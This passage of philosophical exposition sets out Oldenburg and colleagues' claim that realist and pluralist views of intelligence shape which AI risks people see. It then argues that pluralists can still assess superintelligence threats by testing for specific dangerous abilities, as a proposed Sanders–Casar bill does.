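Oldenburg and colleagues argue that views about intelligence affect which dangers people see. Larger language models have improved steadily on many different tasks. A realist may take this as a sign that models are gaining one general ability that will eventually exceed ours, and so worry about superintelligence. A pluralist may see only better performance on the tasks people chose to test. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared such claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. Pluralists tend to worry more about harms in particular settings, such as biased software in criminal courts.

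The link is weaker than this suggests. Oldenburg and colleagues accept that many researchers worry about both kinds of harm, and a realist could believe that superintelligence is possible but centuries away, or that people will control it easily.

A pluralist doesn't have to dismiss the threat either. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists could ask how dangerous a system is to other agents instead of how intelligent it is. We can know that a shark is dangerous to a swimmer without ranking sharks and people on one scale of intelligence. Pluralists can also use Chalmers's argument, because it concerns only particular abilities.

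A pluralist can't infer from a machine's brilliance at mathematics that it will also be good at deceiving people or running a war. They would need separate evidence for each dangerous ability, or evidence that it tends to come with another ability. The bill that Sanders and Casar proposed to ban superintelligence partly works this way. Its warning signs are specific abilities, and a pluralist could support testing for each one.
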